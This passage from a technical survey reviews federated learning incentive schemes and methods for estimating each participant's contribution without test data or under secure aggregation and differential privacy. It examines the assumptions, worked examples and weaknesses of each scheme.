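*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) adapts accuracy shaping to federated learning in a mechanism called RealFM. Participants keep their data, but they tell the server how many points they use, what each point costs them and how they value accuracy. Their data can differ, as long as the joint model is better than any that a participant could train alone. The server can also pay participants some of its profit.

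The biggest change is in how accuracy is valued. Karimireddy and colleagues value every percentage point equally, but Bornstein and colleagues argue that going from 98% to 99% should be worth much more than going from 48% to 49%. They value a model with accuracy a at 1/(1 − a)² − 1, which makes the first improvement worth 7,500 and the second about 0.15.

Bornstein and colleagues tested RealFM with 8 and 16 simulated devices that learned to classify small photographs and handwritten digits. The devices had the same mix of labels in some tests and different mixes in others. In every test, training together produced a more accurate model than training alone. They report that devices contributed up to 10,000 times as much data as under a version that values accuracy linearly, and that the server's benefit was up to 100,000 times as large.

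The devices did not actually contribute this data. Bornstein and colleagues measured how much more accurate the joint model was and used their formula to calculate how much extra data a device would supply in return. If a device's accuracy on the digits rises from 97% to 99%, the formula gives about 74 million more images at the cost they assumed, but the whole collection has 70,000. The enormous gains mostly reflect the steep value formula. The tests also let the server keep all of its profit, so they provide no evidence about the cash payments.

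Huang and colleagues extended accuracy shaping to participants that each care about a different population, such as national cancer registries. If a participant contributes too little data, their rule trains that participant's copy of the model on a smaller share of the data, reduced by just enough to cancel what the participant saved. In a small simulation with two participants, the rule always brought in more data than ordinary federated learning. The theory covers only linear models, and the server has to know which kinds of data each participant can collect.

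### Objections to deliberately weaker models

Giving hospital C a worse model saves no money. If C reads 10,000 new scans a year, the copy it gets at ρ = 1 will be wrong on about 570 more of them than the full model. This harms C's patients, who did not decide how much data C contributed.

Huang and colleagues reply that the penalty is "merely a deterrent", and Karimireddy and colleagues say the same about accuracy shaping. But this defence works only if the server knows the costs and participants respond as the theory predicts. It doesn't apply to the scheme of Sim and colleagues, which gives C a weaker copy because C has less to offer, even if C contributes everything it has. Sim and colleagues can point out that C would reach only 60% accuracy alone, and that the federation can choose a lower ρ.

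Karimireddy and colleagues also concede that free access to data is better for society in the short term, but they argue that collecting as much data as possible will do more good in the long run. Their argument is plausible for self-driving cars, where each new data point is expensive, but much weaker for hospitals that have already labelled their scans for other purposes.

The threat also has a credibility problem. Carrying it out once training is over hurts patients and helps nobody, so a hospital may expect the others to relent. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server always follows the published rule. According to Kuo and colleagues' interviews, members of real federations typically all receive the final model, so the threat would be new.

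Another objection is that these rewards widen the gap between rich and poor participants. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, found this "rich get richer" effect in existing methods and argued that it discourages participants with few resources. In their scheme, the server estimates contributions and then rewards participants accordingly, but the participants' models become equally good in the long run. The scheme suits federations that keep receiving new data, since participants that contribute more get better models sooner.

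Participants can also get around the penalty. Federated averaging sends everyone the current joint model in each round, so a participant due for a weak final copy can keep the last good one. Huang and colleagues suggest trusting participants to follow the protocol, or using secure hardware or encrypted software that reveals only the final copy. Bornstein and colleagues assume that devices are honest, but mention that the server could have participants that contribute less train a smaller model, so they never hold the full one.

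Nothing technical stops hospital A from giving its copy to C, either. At €10,000 per percentage point, the full model is worth about €57,000 more to C than its own copy at ρ = 1. A can duplicate the file for free, so both hospitals gain at any price between zero and about €57,000. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that participants don't make such deals, but a federation would have to forbid them by contract.

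Finally, the server has to trust the data. Sim and colleagues assume that participants are honest, and Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that a server without access to the data would need some way to detect fakes. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) tries to combine fair rewards with honest reporting. It requires that a participant can't raise its score by replacing its true dataset with one that would train a different model. The paper assumes that each participant submits only one dataset, so it doesn't cover a hospital that splits its records and joins twice under different names.

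## Estimating contribution when the server has no test data

According to *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026), most contribution measures evaluate models on an external test set. Recent methods still do, and the one in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* assumes that the server keeps a fixed test set. But federations exist because nobody may pool the records, so the server often has no test data.

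### Who would own the test set

A university that runs the server for hospitals A, B and C could ask them to donate some scans for testing, but privacy rules may forbid it. It could have the hospitals test each model on records they have held back, as the centres in the Cancer AI Alliance do, but then each hospital would report the accuracies that determine its own pay. Or it could use a public dataset, which will resemble some hospitals' patients more than others'.

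Suppose hospitals A and B treat adults and hospital C treats children. Their Shapley values are 15, 15 and 2 when measured on adult scans alone, and 3, 3 and 24 on children's scans alone. Because Shapley values are additive, each hospital's value on a mixed test set is the weighted average of its values on the two kinds of scan. If a tenth of the test scans come from children, C gets 13% of the credit, and if half of them do, it gets 42%.

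Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, found in real data that a provider's value can depend on the test set. They divided used-car sales records among three simulated providers and scored the providers on two test sets with cars from different manufacturers. They did the same with credit card transactions, using one test set of large payments and one of small ones. The leave-one-out values changed markedly with the test set, while the Shapley values changed less.

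Small changes to a test set can also change the estimates. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) calculated Shapley values for single training records, using a model that classifies a case by its five most similar training examples. When they added random noise to the test cases, as someone might do to protect privacy, the values shrank towards zero and fewer of them were positive. Their correction largely restores the original values, but it needs the spread of the values under the clean test set, which a server doesn't have if it holds only the noisy set.

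*Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* instead proposes cross-validation, training on part of the contributed data and testing on the rest. In a federation, the participants also hold the test portion, so they would again report their own scores.

### Reported dataset size

The server could pay for dataset size, which requires no test data, but it can't check how many scans each hospital has. If hospital C reports 3,000 scans instead of 1,000, its weight in federated averaging rises from 10% to 25%, and so does its share of any reward proportional to size.

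*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) simulated training with 100 participants, ten of which trained in each round. When one participant tripled the amount of data it reported, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, fell by 2.6% under federated averaging and by 3.2% to 3.8% under three more elaborate algorithms.

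Wu and colleagues propose checking a participant's reported data size against the change in its model's parameters. A participant takes one training step per batch of data, so dividing the total change by the size of an average step gives roughly the number of batches. The steps don't all point the same way, so a small extra network on the participant's side estimates a correction factor. The server compares this factor with the range it found in its own training runs. With this check, accuracy stayed close to its level under honest reporting.

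But the participant also sends the average gradient, which the server uses to calculate the size of a step. A participant that reported a gradient a third of its true size would seem to have three times as many batches, with a normal correction factor. Wu and colleagues tested only the simpler lie. They also left data quality to future work, so 1,000 wrongly labelled scans would still count as much as 1,000 correct ones.

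### Cosine similarity

An update is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, take the direction of the combined update as the standard and score participants by how closely they agree with it. The server first scales all updates to the same length. The utility of a coalition S is then:

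v(S) = cos(update of S, update of the full group)

The Shapley value for this utility is the *cosine gradient Shapley value*, or CGSV. Calculating it exactly would still require evaluating every coalition, so the server approximates it by scoring each participant on the cosine similarity between their update and the combined update. The server needs no test data, but it must see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

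Xu, Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortcut's error, but the bound is weak. Under the theorem's assumptions it can't be less than 1, while the exact values of all participants add up to 1. In their experiment on randomly generated vectors, however, the shortcut was faster and more accurate than sampling orders of arrival.

#### A hospital with rare data

Suppose a model has two parameters, one for detecting a common disease and one for detecting a rare disease. Hospitals A and B see only the common disease, and hospital C sees only the rare one. With equal weights, the combined update points in the direction (2, 1).

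| Hospital | Update | Cosine with the combined update | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.894 | 40% |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.894 | 40% |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.447 | 20% |

C gets half as much credit as A, even though only C teaches the model about the rare disease, while B could still teach it about the common one if A left. The exact values are almost the same (39.9%, 39.9% and 20.2%), so the problem is the utility, which measures agreement with the majority, and not the shortcut. If there were nine hospitals like A, C's share would be 1.2%. If C's update also undid some of A's and B's progress, for example (−0.6, 0.8), its cosine would be −0.12, as if its data were harmful.

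The scores also set the weights for combining the next round's updates, so a low score for C moves the standard further from C's updates. Xu, Lyu and colleagues smooth the scores by giving the old score 95% of the weight in each round. Even so, if the hospitals kept sending the same updates, C's weight would fall from 20% to about 8% after twenty more rounds and 2% after fifty. Real updates change direction as the model learns, which can raise a low score. In one test, the participant with the most varied data started with a low score but soon recovered.

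#### Partial updates as rewards

Xu, Lyu and colleagues pay participants by returning only part of the combined update. If r(i) is participant i's smoothed score, the server sends it this fraction of the numbers:

fraction(i) = tanh(β × r(i)) / largest tanh(β × r)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The server keeps the largest numbers in the combined update and sets the others to zero. The participant then adds the result to its copy of the model. A larger β makes the scheme more generous. In the example, C gets 52% of the numbers at β = 1 and 96% at β = 10, while A and B always get all of them.

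With only two parameters, 52% rounds down to one number, so C would receive only the larger one, which concerns the common disease. C's copy changes only through what the server returns, so C's model would learn nothing about the rare disease, even though C supplied the scans.

The scheme does better when participants differ in quality. In one test, five participants had 600 handwritten digits each, and three had random labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images. Those three had average scores of 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the two with clean labels. The server withheld 35%, 68% and 83% of the numbers from the three and less than 4% from the other two. Scoring never took more than 0.4 times as long as training, while a Shapley method with a test set took up to 140 times as long.

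### The volume of the data

Another approach is to value the data by their diversity. Xu, Wu and colleagues write a dataset as a table X with one row per record and one column per feature, such as age or blood pressure, and define its volume as:

volume(X) = √det(XᵀX)

With two records and two features, the volume of a dataset is the area of the parallelogram that the two rows span. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a volume of 1, while the nearly identical records (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a volume of 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues value several participants by using volume as the utility in the Shapley formula.

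A participant can inflate its volume by copying records. With eight features, sending every record twice would multiply the volume by 16. Xu, Wu and colleagues therefore divide the range of possible records into small cubes and replace the records in each cube with their average. They then multiply the volume by a small bonus for cubes that hold many records. With their recommended setting, copying can raise the value by only about 10%. However, the measure loses some detail, because a wider cube also merges records that aren't copies.

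A dataset with more volume doesn't always produce a more accurate model. Xu, Wu and colleagues prove that more volume means a smaller error for a simple linear model with a single feature, but there are counterexamples with more features. When they drew pairs of random datasets of equal size, with up to ten features, the one with more volume gave the smaller error more than half of the time, which shows only that volume predicts error better than chance. In a test with eight simulated providers, adding the datasets with the most volume first reduced the error on credit card and taxi-fare data, though the results were noisier on new cases than on the training data.

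Volume also ignores the labels, so a hospital could get every diagnosis wrong without lowering its data's measured value. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, cites earlier work that found this to be a frequent reason for poor results.

In a federation, the server doesn't have the table X. For the plain version of volume, each hospital could send only XᵀX, a small table of totals, because these totals can be added across hospitals. But the server would have to trust them, just as it would have to trust a reported number of scans.

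### The spread of an update over the classes

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, return to the updates but don't compare them with the majority's. They look at the model's last layer, which has one row of numbers for each class the model can recognise, for example each disease. If M is the change to this layer, the server calculates:

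1. A = MMᵀ, a table with one row and one column per class
2. the eigenvalues of A, divided by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on
3. entropy = −Σ p × log p

Late in training, the rows for different classes point in nearly unrelated directions, so each share roughly measures how much of the update concerns one class. With four diseases, a hospital whose update covers all of them equally scores log 4, or 1.39. One that covers two equally scores 0.69, and one that changes a single row scores 0. In a scheme called SpectralFed, the server smooths these scores over the rounds and uses them as weights.

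The software used in the experiments divides A by a different measure of A's size. The hospital with two diseases would then score 35% as much as the one with four, instead of 50%. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues treat the different divisor as only a change of scale, but it would matter if the scores set payments.

Entropy depends little on the amount of data, since 100 scans spread evenly over four diseases can score about as well as 10,000. It also gives specialists low scores, although it doesn't penalize disagreement with the majority. If hospital C sees only the rare disease, its update has low entropy, just as it would if C saw only the common one.

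A second scheme, SpectralFuse, adds a class-by-class version of the cosine score. It compares each class's part of a participant's last-layer update with the same part of the combined update and averages the cosines. This measure comes from an earlier method, ShapFed, whose developers call the measure a class-specific Shapley value. A Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, merges this score with the entropy. It gives more weight to whichever score ranks the participants more consistently from round to round. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent score may not be accurate, and the server can't check because it never knows the true contributions. In one run, the filter came to favour the cosine score although the entropy matched their reference measure better.

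#### Results

That yardstick was *standalone accuracy*, the accuracy a participant reaches on a held-out test set by training alone. They correlated it with each method's weights on four image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, were each split among five participants. FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, is naturally divided by writer, and they used 100 of its writers. FedISIC contains images of skin lesions from six sources. In the "random mix" rows, each participant gets a random share of each category, so some participants have almost none of a category and others have most of it.

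| Data and division | Cosine (CGSV) | Class-by-class cosine (ShapFed) | Entropy (SpectralFed) | Both (SpectralFuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, different categories | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, different amounts | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, random mix | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, random mix | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| FEMNIST, by writer | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
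| FedISIC, by source | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The combined method did best on all the artificial divisions shown here. On the two natural divisions, which are closer to a real federation, the older class-by-class cosine method did slightly better. All the correlations on FEMNIST were weak.

The scores did little to improve the model on CIFAR-10, where the differences in accuracy were mostly about a point or less and equal weights did best in the most uneven random mix. On FedISIC, weighting by entropy raised accuracy from 51.3% to 55.6% compared with equal weights.

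### Probing the model class by class

Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, estimate what each participant's model has learned about each class. Their method, CELM, works on the logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. For every participant and class, the server does the following:

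1. It starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the image in 200 small steps to make the logit for that class as high as possible, with a penalty for extreme pixel values.
2. It subtracts a baseline, the average result of the same procedure on the previous joint model, and sets negative results to zero. The remainder is the participant's evidence for that class.
3. It divides the participant's evidence by the total evidence of all participants for that class.
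4. It averages these shares over the classes to get the participant's score.

A model trained on many examples of a disease should allow a high logit for it, while a model trained on none should not. Suppose A and B each have evidence of 6 for the common disease and 0 for the rare one, and C has 0 and 3. Each disease carries half the total score, so A and B get 25% each for the common disease and C gets 50% for the rare one. C now has the highest score, whereas the cosine method gave it the lowest.

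This may overcorrect. C would still get 50% if its evidence for the rare disease were 0.1 instead of 3, because nobody else has any and every class counts equally, however few patients it affects.

Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues tested CELM with one or more participants holding categories that were rare or missing elsewhere. The baselines included equal weights, CGSV and a method that scores participants on a test set.

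| Accuracy on the rare categories | Equal weights | With a test set (CFFL) | Cosine (CGSV) | CELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 81.8% | 83.0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 44.7% | 0% | 61.2% |

The cosine method failed completely here, as expected from the two-parameter example. CELM also reached 70.2% accuracy on FedISIC, compared with 61.3% for equal weights. Its advantage was smaller on a 47-category dataset of letters and digits, where the method with a test set sometimes did better. When the participants' data were alike, CELM did no better than equal weights.

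The server does this probing only in the first 5% of rounds (ten of 200 for CIFAR-10), then freezes the scores. This saves computation, but a participant that stopped making an effort in round eleven would lose nothing. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues assume that participants don't try to corrupt the training, and they warn that a badly calibrated, overconfident model can distort the scores.

The probing images look like noise and show no recognisable training examples, but the evidence also lets the server estimate fairly well how many examples of each class a participant has. On the most uneven division of CIFAR-10, these estimates were more than four times closer to the truth than assuming that every participant has the same mix of classes. If the participant is a hospital, the server can work out roughly which diseases its patients have.

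### What to judge the scores against

Xu, Lyu and colleagues and Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues use standalone accuracy as their benchmark. It requires training only one extra model per participant, and a laboratory has the test set that a real server lacks. But standalone accuracy doesn't show what a participant adds to the others' data.

The three hospitals from the Shapley example reached accuracies of 70%, 70% and 60% alone. Suppose a method without test data gives them scores of 40, 40 and 20:

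| | A | B | C | Correlation with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% | 1 |
| Shapley value | 12 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out value | 4 | 4 | 10 | −1 |

The scores pass the test perfectly, yet they are the same shares that the cosine method gave in the two-parameter example, where the hospitals were very unequal in usefulness. Correlation also ignores the size of the differences. C would get 29% of the money under the Shapley values but 20% under these scores. Scores of 34, 34 and 32 would also have a perfect correlation, and everyone would get almost the same amount.

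A high correlation with standalone accuracy is still useful for spotting participants with very little data or bad labels. It is least convincing when participants have different kinds of data, where Chen and colleagues found that scoring each participant by its own model did worse than the Shapley value. Having few participants is also a problem. With five, each correlation is computed from five points, and ShapFed's results on the random mixes had a standard deviation above 0.5 between runs.

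Computing the exact Shapley value for five participants would require training 31 models, which is feasible with networks this small. The exact value would be a better benchmark, although researchers dispute that one too. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) points out that methods such as volume generally define different rules for valuing data, so there is no reason to expect them to match the Shapley value. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) studies how much the ranking of data changes with the choice of utility, for a family of measures that includes the Shapley value.

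Researchers disagree most sharply about how to score participants with rare data, whom they call Mavericks. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) proves that Mavericks get low scores early in training and conjectures that the Shapley value can't assess them fairly. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) calculates a separate Shapley value for each class and accounts for how difficult the class is. The low scores come partly from using plain accuracy as the utility, so hospitals that want to reward C for rare data need a measure that gives rare diseases more weight, such as the macro F1 score.

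## Measuring contribution when updates are encrypted or noised

Most of the methods that work without test data need the server to see each participant's update separately. Many federations don't allow this, because an update can reveal the records used to compute it.

Suppose a hospital trains a model that predicts recovery time as w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + b, and takes one training step on one patient, aged 64 with a blood pressure of 150. The step changes b by some number, w₁ by 64 times that number, and w₂ by 150 times that number. If the number is 0.02, the update to (w₁, w₂, b) is (1.28, 3.00, 0.02). The server can divide the first two entries by the third to get the patient's age and blood pressure.

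Training on many records blends them together, which makes it much harder to reconstruct any one of them. But attackers can sometimes still do so, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues write in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (2026) that the law often forbids exposing individual updates in regulated environments.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

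Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that, for one parameter, hospitals A, B and C want to send 5, 3 and 1. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 25, and B and C share 60.

| Hospital | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
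|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 40 + 25 | 70 |
| B | 3 | − 40 + 60 | 23 |
| C | 1 | − 25 − 60 | −84 |
| **Sum** | **9** | **0** | **9** |

The hospitals mask every parameter this way, using masks from a range so wide that no one can infer anything about the true number from the masked one. If C's connection failed, its masks would stay in the sum, so practical protocols include a way to recover them.

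### The models that remain visible

The server has the old joint model, M₀, and the new one, M. It can score both, but it can't rebuild the model of any other coalition. Each participant also knows its own update, U, so it can build two more models: M₀ + U, the old model plus its own update, and M − U, the new model without it. Together, these models cover all eight coalitions when there are three hospitals, but only 22 of 1,024 when there are ten participants.

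Each contributor can still compute its own leave-one-out value, which needs only M and M − U, but nobody else can check the result without U. Hospital A's true score is 34 − 30 = 4, but A could get a score of 12 by falsely reporting that B and C reach only 22 without it.

### Scoring everybody else

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that use only the visible models. They start in the same way:

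1. After a training round, the server publishes the new joint model. Everybody already has the old one and a shared test set.
2. Each participant builds its two extra models and scores them on the test set.
3. It reports the differences in utility to the server.
4. The server turns the reports into scores and rescales them to add up to the joint model's utility.

The simpler score, *Fair-Private*, averages what a participant adds when it joins last and what it adds when it joins first:

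α = ½ × ([v(M) − v(M − U)] + [v(M₀ + U) − v(M₀)])

For A this is the average of 4 and 20, or 12. B also gets 12 and C gets 10. These are exactly their Shapley values. The match is likely to be worse for larger groups, because the score ignores every coalition of intermediate size. The score also scales each participant's update by 1/n, so with ten participants, "A alone" means the old model moved a tenth of the way towards A's model.

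Fair-Private meets three of Shapley's axioms (efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition) but not additivity. With four or more participants, any method that keeps some coalitions hidden must give up at least one axiom, because only the Shapley value meets all four and computing it requires those coalitions. A bigger problem is that participants still evaluate their own contributions.

The other score, *Everybody-Else*, has each participant report what the others are worth:

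r = ½ × ([v(M) − v(M₀ + U)] + [v(M − U) − v(M₀)])

A's report is the average of 34 − 20 and 30, which is 22. B's is also 22 and C's is 24. To score A, the server adds up the reports of the other n − 1 participants and divides the sum by n − 1 twice, once to average the reports and once to split each report among the participants it describes. A gets (22 + 24) / 4 = 11.5, B also gets 11.5 and C gets 11.

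#### Almost equal payments

Everybody-Else does not satisfy the null player condition, which requires that a participant who adds nothing scores zero. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues show this with three participants that add 0, 1 and 2 to any coalition. The participants score 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so the one that adds nothing gets three fifths as much as the best one. The researchers consider this a minor drawback, because a free-rider could disguise itself by sending noise anyway.

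Everybody-Else and Fair-Private rank honest participants identically, because a participant's report r and its Fair-Private score α always add up to the total gain from the round. But Everybody-Else divides the gaps between their payments by (n − 1)², where n is the number of participants, so it distinguishes between them less as the group grows. If nine participants share €90,000, and eight contribute equally while the ninth contributes nothing, Everybody-Else pays the free-rider €9,844 and each of the others €10,020.

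#### A way around the guarantee

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that no participant can directly manipulate its own score, because its reports don't enter its own sum. A participant can still raise its score indirectly, because its reports enter the other participants' sums and the server rescales all the scores at the end. If A reports that everyone else is worth 0, its own unscaled score stays at 11.5, but B's falls to 6 and C's to 5.5. After rescaling, A gets 17 of the 34 points instead of 11.5.

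The paper acknowledges that a participant could lower the others' scores. In a test with six participants, each one's reports determined between 13% and 31% of every other participant's score. The paper suggests looking for suspicious reports or replacing the sum with a median. With three hospitals a median wouldn't help, because each hospital is scored by only two others and the median of two numbers is their average.

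The scheme also assumes that participants join every round, train honestly, don't collude and don't sign up under several names. The server needs a representative test set that it can share with everyone, and this may have to be artificial. An earlier version of the idea, in *Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning* (ERCIM News), needed no common test set.

#### Results

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on skin lesions, brain scans, tissue samples and CIFAR-10, with nine simulated participants whose data differed. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the participants matched the one from round-by-round Shapley values, which a server can calculate only if it sees every update.

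| Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Brain scans | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tissue samples | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The new scores also correlated with the exact Shapley values, which the researchers computed by retraining a model for every coalition. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. With 15 participants instead of nine, both new scores still had correlations of at least 0.84 with the round-by-round values.

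These tests used honest reports. The researchers also compared the sizes of the scores, but they first subtracted the lowest score from each, which hides how close together the Everybody-Else scores are. A federation could do the same before paying, but then its lowest-ranked member would always get nothing, however good its data.

### Shapley values on encrypted data

Another approach keeps all the coalitions but encrypts everything. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, use it to calculate round-by-round Shapley values when both the models and the test data are private. Their simpler protocol, HESV, needs one server:

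1. The participants share a key that the server doesn't have. They encrypt their models and their test cases and upload them.
2. For every round and every coalition, the server averages the encrypted models and runs the result on the encrypted test cases.
3. Homomorphic encryption can't easily handle the non-linear steps between a network's layers. The server therefore sends the intermediate results to a participant, which decrypts them, does the step and encrypts the outcome again.
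4. At the end, a participant decrypts the comparison between predictions and true labels and tells the server how many were right.

Multiplying two encrypted numbers is very slow, so the faster protocol, SecSV, encrypts only the models and splits each test value into two random-looking parts that add up to it. For a patient aged 64, one server might get 812 and the other −748. Each server runs the encrypted model on its own parts, and adding the results gives the answer for the original values.

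SecSV also skips many test cases. If hospital A's model and hospital B's model both diagnose a patient correctly, their average almost certainly will too, so the servers count it as correct without testing it. Zheng and colleagues prove that this shortcut is always right for linear models. For other models, they found that only a tiny share of cases were wrongly skipped.

The timing tests ran on one workstation, with five participants and ten rounds. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, HESV took about 76 hours and SecSV took 11 hours, or about three with skipping. The same calculation took 17 minutes without encryption. Simple linear models took at most 73 minutes, even with HESV. Giving each round its own processor core made the calculations about ten times as fast. The errors were usually negligible.

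Three hours is acceptable for a federation that trains for weeks. But ten participants would have 33 times as many coalitions as five, so the computation would take about four days at the same speed. Real networks are also far larger than those tested.

Zheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes. All participants hold the same key, so any one of them could expose everyone's models by giving it to the server. The protocols keep the data secret, but participants do some of the calculations and could falsify the results.

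### Clues from many rounds

A server can also learn something about individual participants from the sums alone. When a company trains a model on phones, it picks a random group for each round and knows who is in it. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, score each participant by how the joint model improved in its rounds. Improvements normally shrink as training goes on, so their rules look for exceptions:

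- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone in it gains a point.
- Everyone in that previous round loses a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point.

Suppose phones P and Q raise the model's accuracy by one percentage point in the first round, R and S raise it by two in the second, and P and T lower it by one in the third. R and S then each have a score of +1, Q and T have −1, and P has −2. Three rounds are weak evidence, since Q's score may be low only because it was paired with P, but the effects of such pairings tend to even out over many rounds.

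Pejó and colleagues tested this for 100 rounds with 5, 25 and 100 participants, whose labels ranged from all correct to completely random. The scores ranked participants by label quality much better than chance, but less accurately in larger groups. They were also less accurate than leave-one-out with visible updates.

The scores are poor at catching free-riders. When one participant out of 100 sent an update of zeros, it scored better than the average honest participant in two of the four tests. The scores did distinguish a participant that sent the reverse of its true update. In a group of five, it scored around −30, while the honest participants averaged between −3 and −5. Pejó and colleagues describe the method as exploiting a privacy leak and list ways to close it, such as hiding who took part in each round.

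Hospitals usually all train in every round, so there are no random groups to compare. *FedGT* (2023) instead assigns participants to several overlapping groups, runs secure aggregation separately in each, and uses the group results to infer which participants are probably malicious. Groups of one would reveal every update to the server, and a single group would be ordinary secure aggregation, so the federation has to choose how much privacy to give up.

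*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines the two ideas by comparing overlapping groups within and across rounds. The paper simulates 15 participants and scores how well each method identifies attackers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed attackers and false accusations. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the combination scored 0.72 to 0.88, depending on the number of attackers, and group testing over many rounds scored 0.42 to 0.70. On skin lesion data, a cosine method that needs the individual updates did better when there were only one or three attackers.

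Using many rounds weakens the privacy protection because a participant's model hardly changes between rounds late in training. If the server gets the sum for A, B and C in round 19 and the sum for A and B in round 20, it can subtract the second from the first to approximate C's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of groups that avoid this to future work.

### Noise lowers the measured contribution

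Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the joint model can still reveal something about the records. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. In federated training, a participant typically shortens its update if it exceeds a maximum length, then adds noise proportional to that maximum. The maximum is hard to choose, because a high one means a lot of noise and a low one cuts off useful information. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it automatically when fine-tuning language models and reports an average accuracy gain of 6.6% over earlier methods. Such methods reduce the accuracy lost to privacy protection but don't eliminate the loss.

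The cost falls mostly on small participants. Suppose a hospital shares only the total of its patients' measurements and adds noise to it. Under the variant of differential privacy in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to ε, a number that caps how much any one record can affect what the hospital sends. If ε = 1 requires noise with 100 times the variance of a single patient's measurement, a hospital with 100 patients gets these results:

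| Privacy setting | Equivalent number of patients without noise | Value of the data |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100 | 2.31 |
| ε = 1 | 50 | 1.97 |
| ε = 0.5 | 33 | 1.77 |
| ε = 0.1 | 9 | 1.16 |

The value is the expected reduction in uncertainty, ½ × ln(1 + equivalent patients), for someone whose prior knowledge is equivalent to one patient's measurement. A hospital with 6,000 patients could add the same noise as its small neighbour at ε = 1 and still have the equivalent of about 5,900 patients.

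*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* uses this effect to make participants trade reward for privacy. Each participant chooses its own ε and sends noised summaries of its data. A mediator values each coalition by how much its summaries change the shared prior beliefs about the model's parameters. The paper proves that when a participant adds more noise, it lowers the expected value of every coalition it belongs to. The mediator sets rewards with the Shapley-based formula of Sim and colleagues, so a participant that chooses strong privacy can expect a weaker model. To make a weaker copy, the mediator multiplies the summaries by a factor between 0 and 1 before it calculates the model. This requires no further private information from anyone.

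This penalty discourages participants from adding more noise than they need, but it holds only on average, because an unlucky draw of noise can make bad data look surprising and therefore valuable. The mediator also trusts each participant's account of its data and noise, and the paper relies on contracts and trusted platforms to keep participants honest.

The third weakness is in the guarantee that nobody does worse by joining. The scheme compares each reward with a model trained on the participant's *noised* data, but a hospital that trains alone doesn't need to add noise. The hospital with 100 patients and ε = 0.1 is therefore guaranteed only a model as good as one trained on nine patients' data, and it could do much better by training alone on all 100. In practice the other participants' data may make up the difference, but the scheme doesn't guarantee that it will.

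### Noise-aware weights for language models

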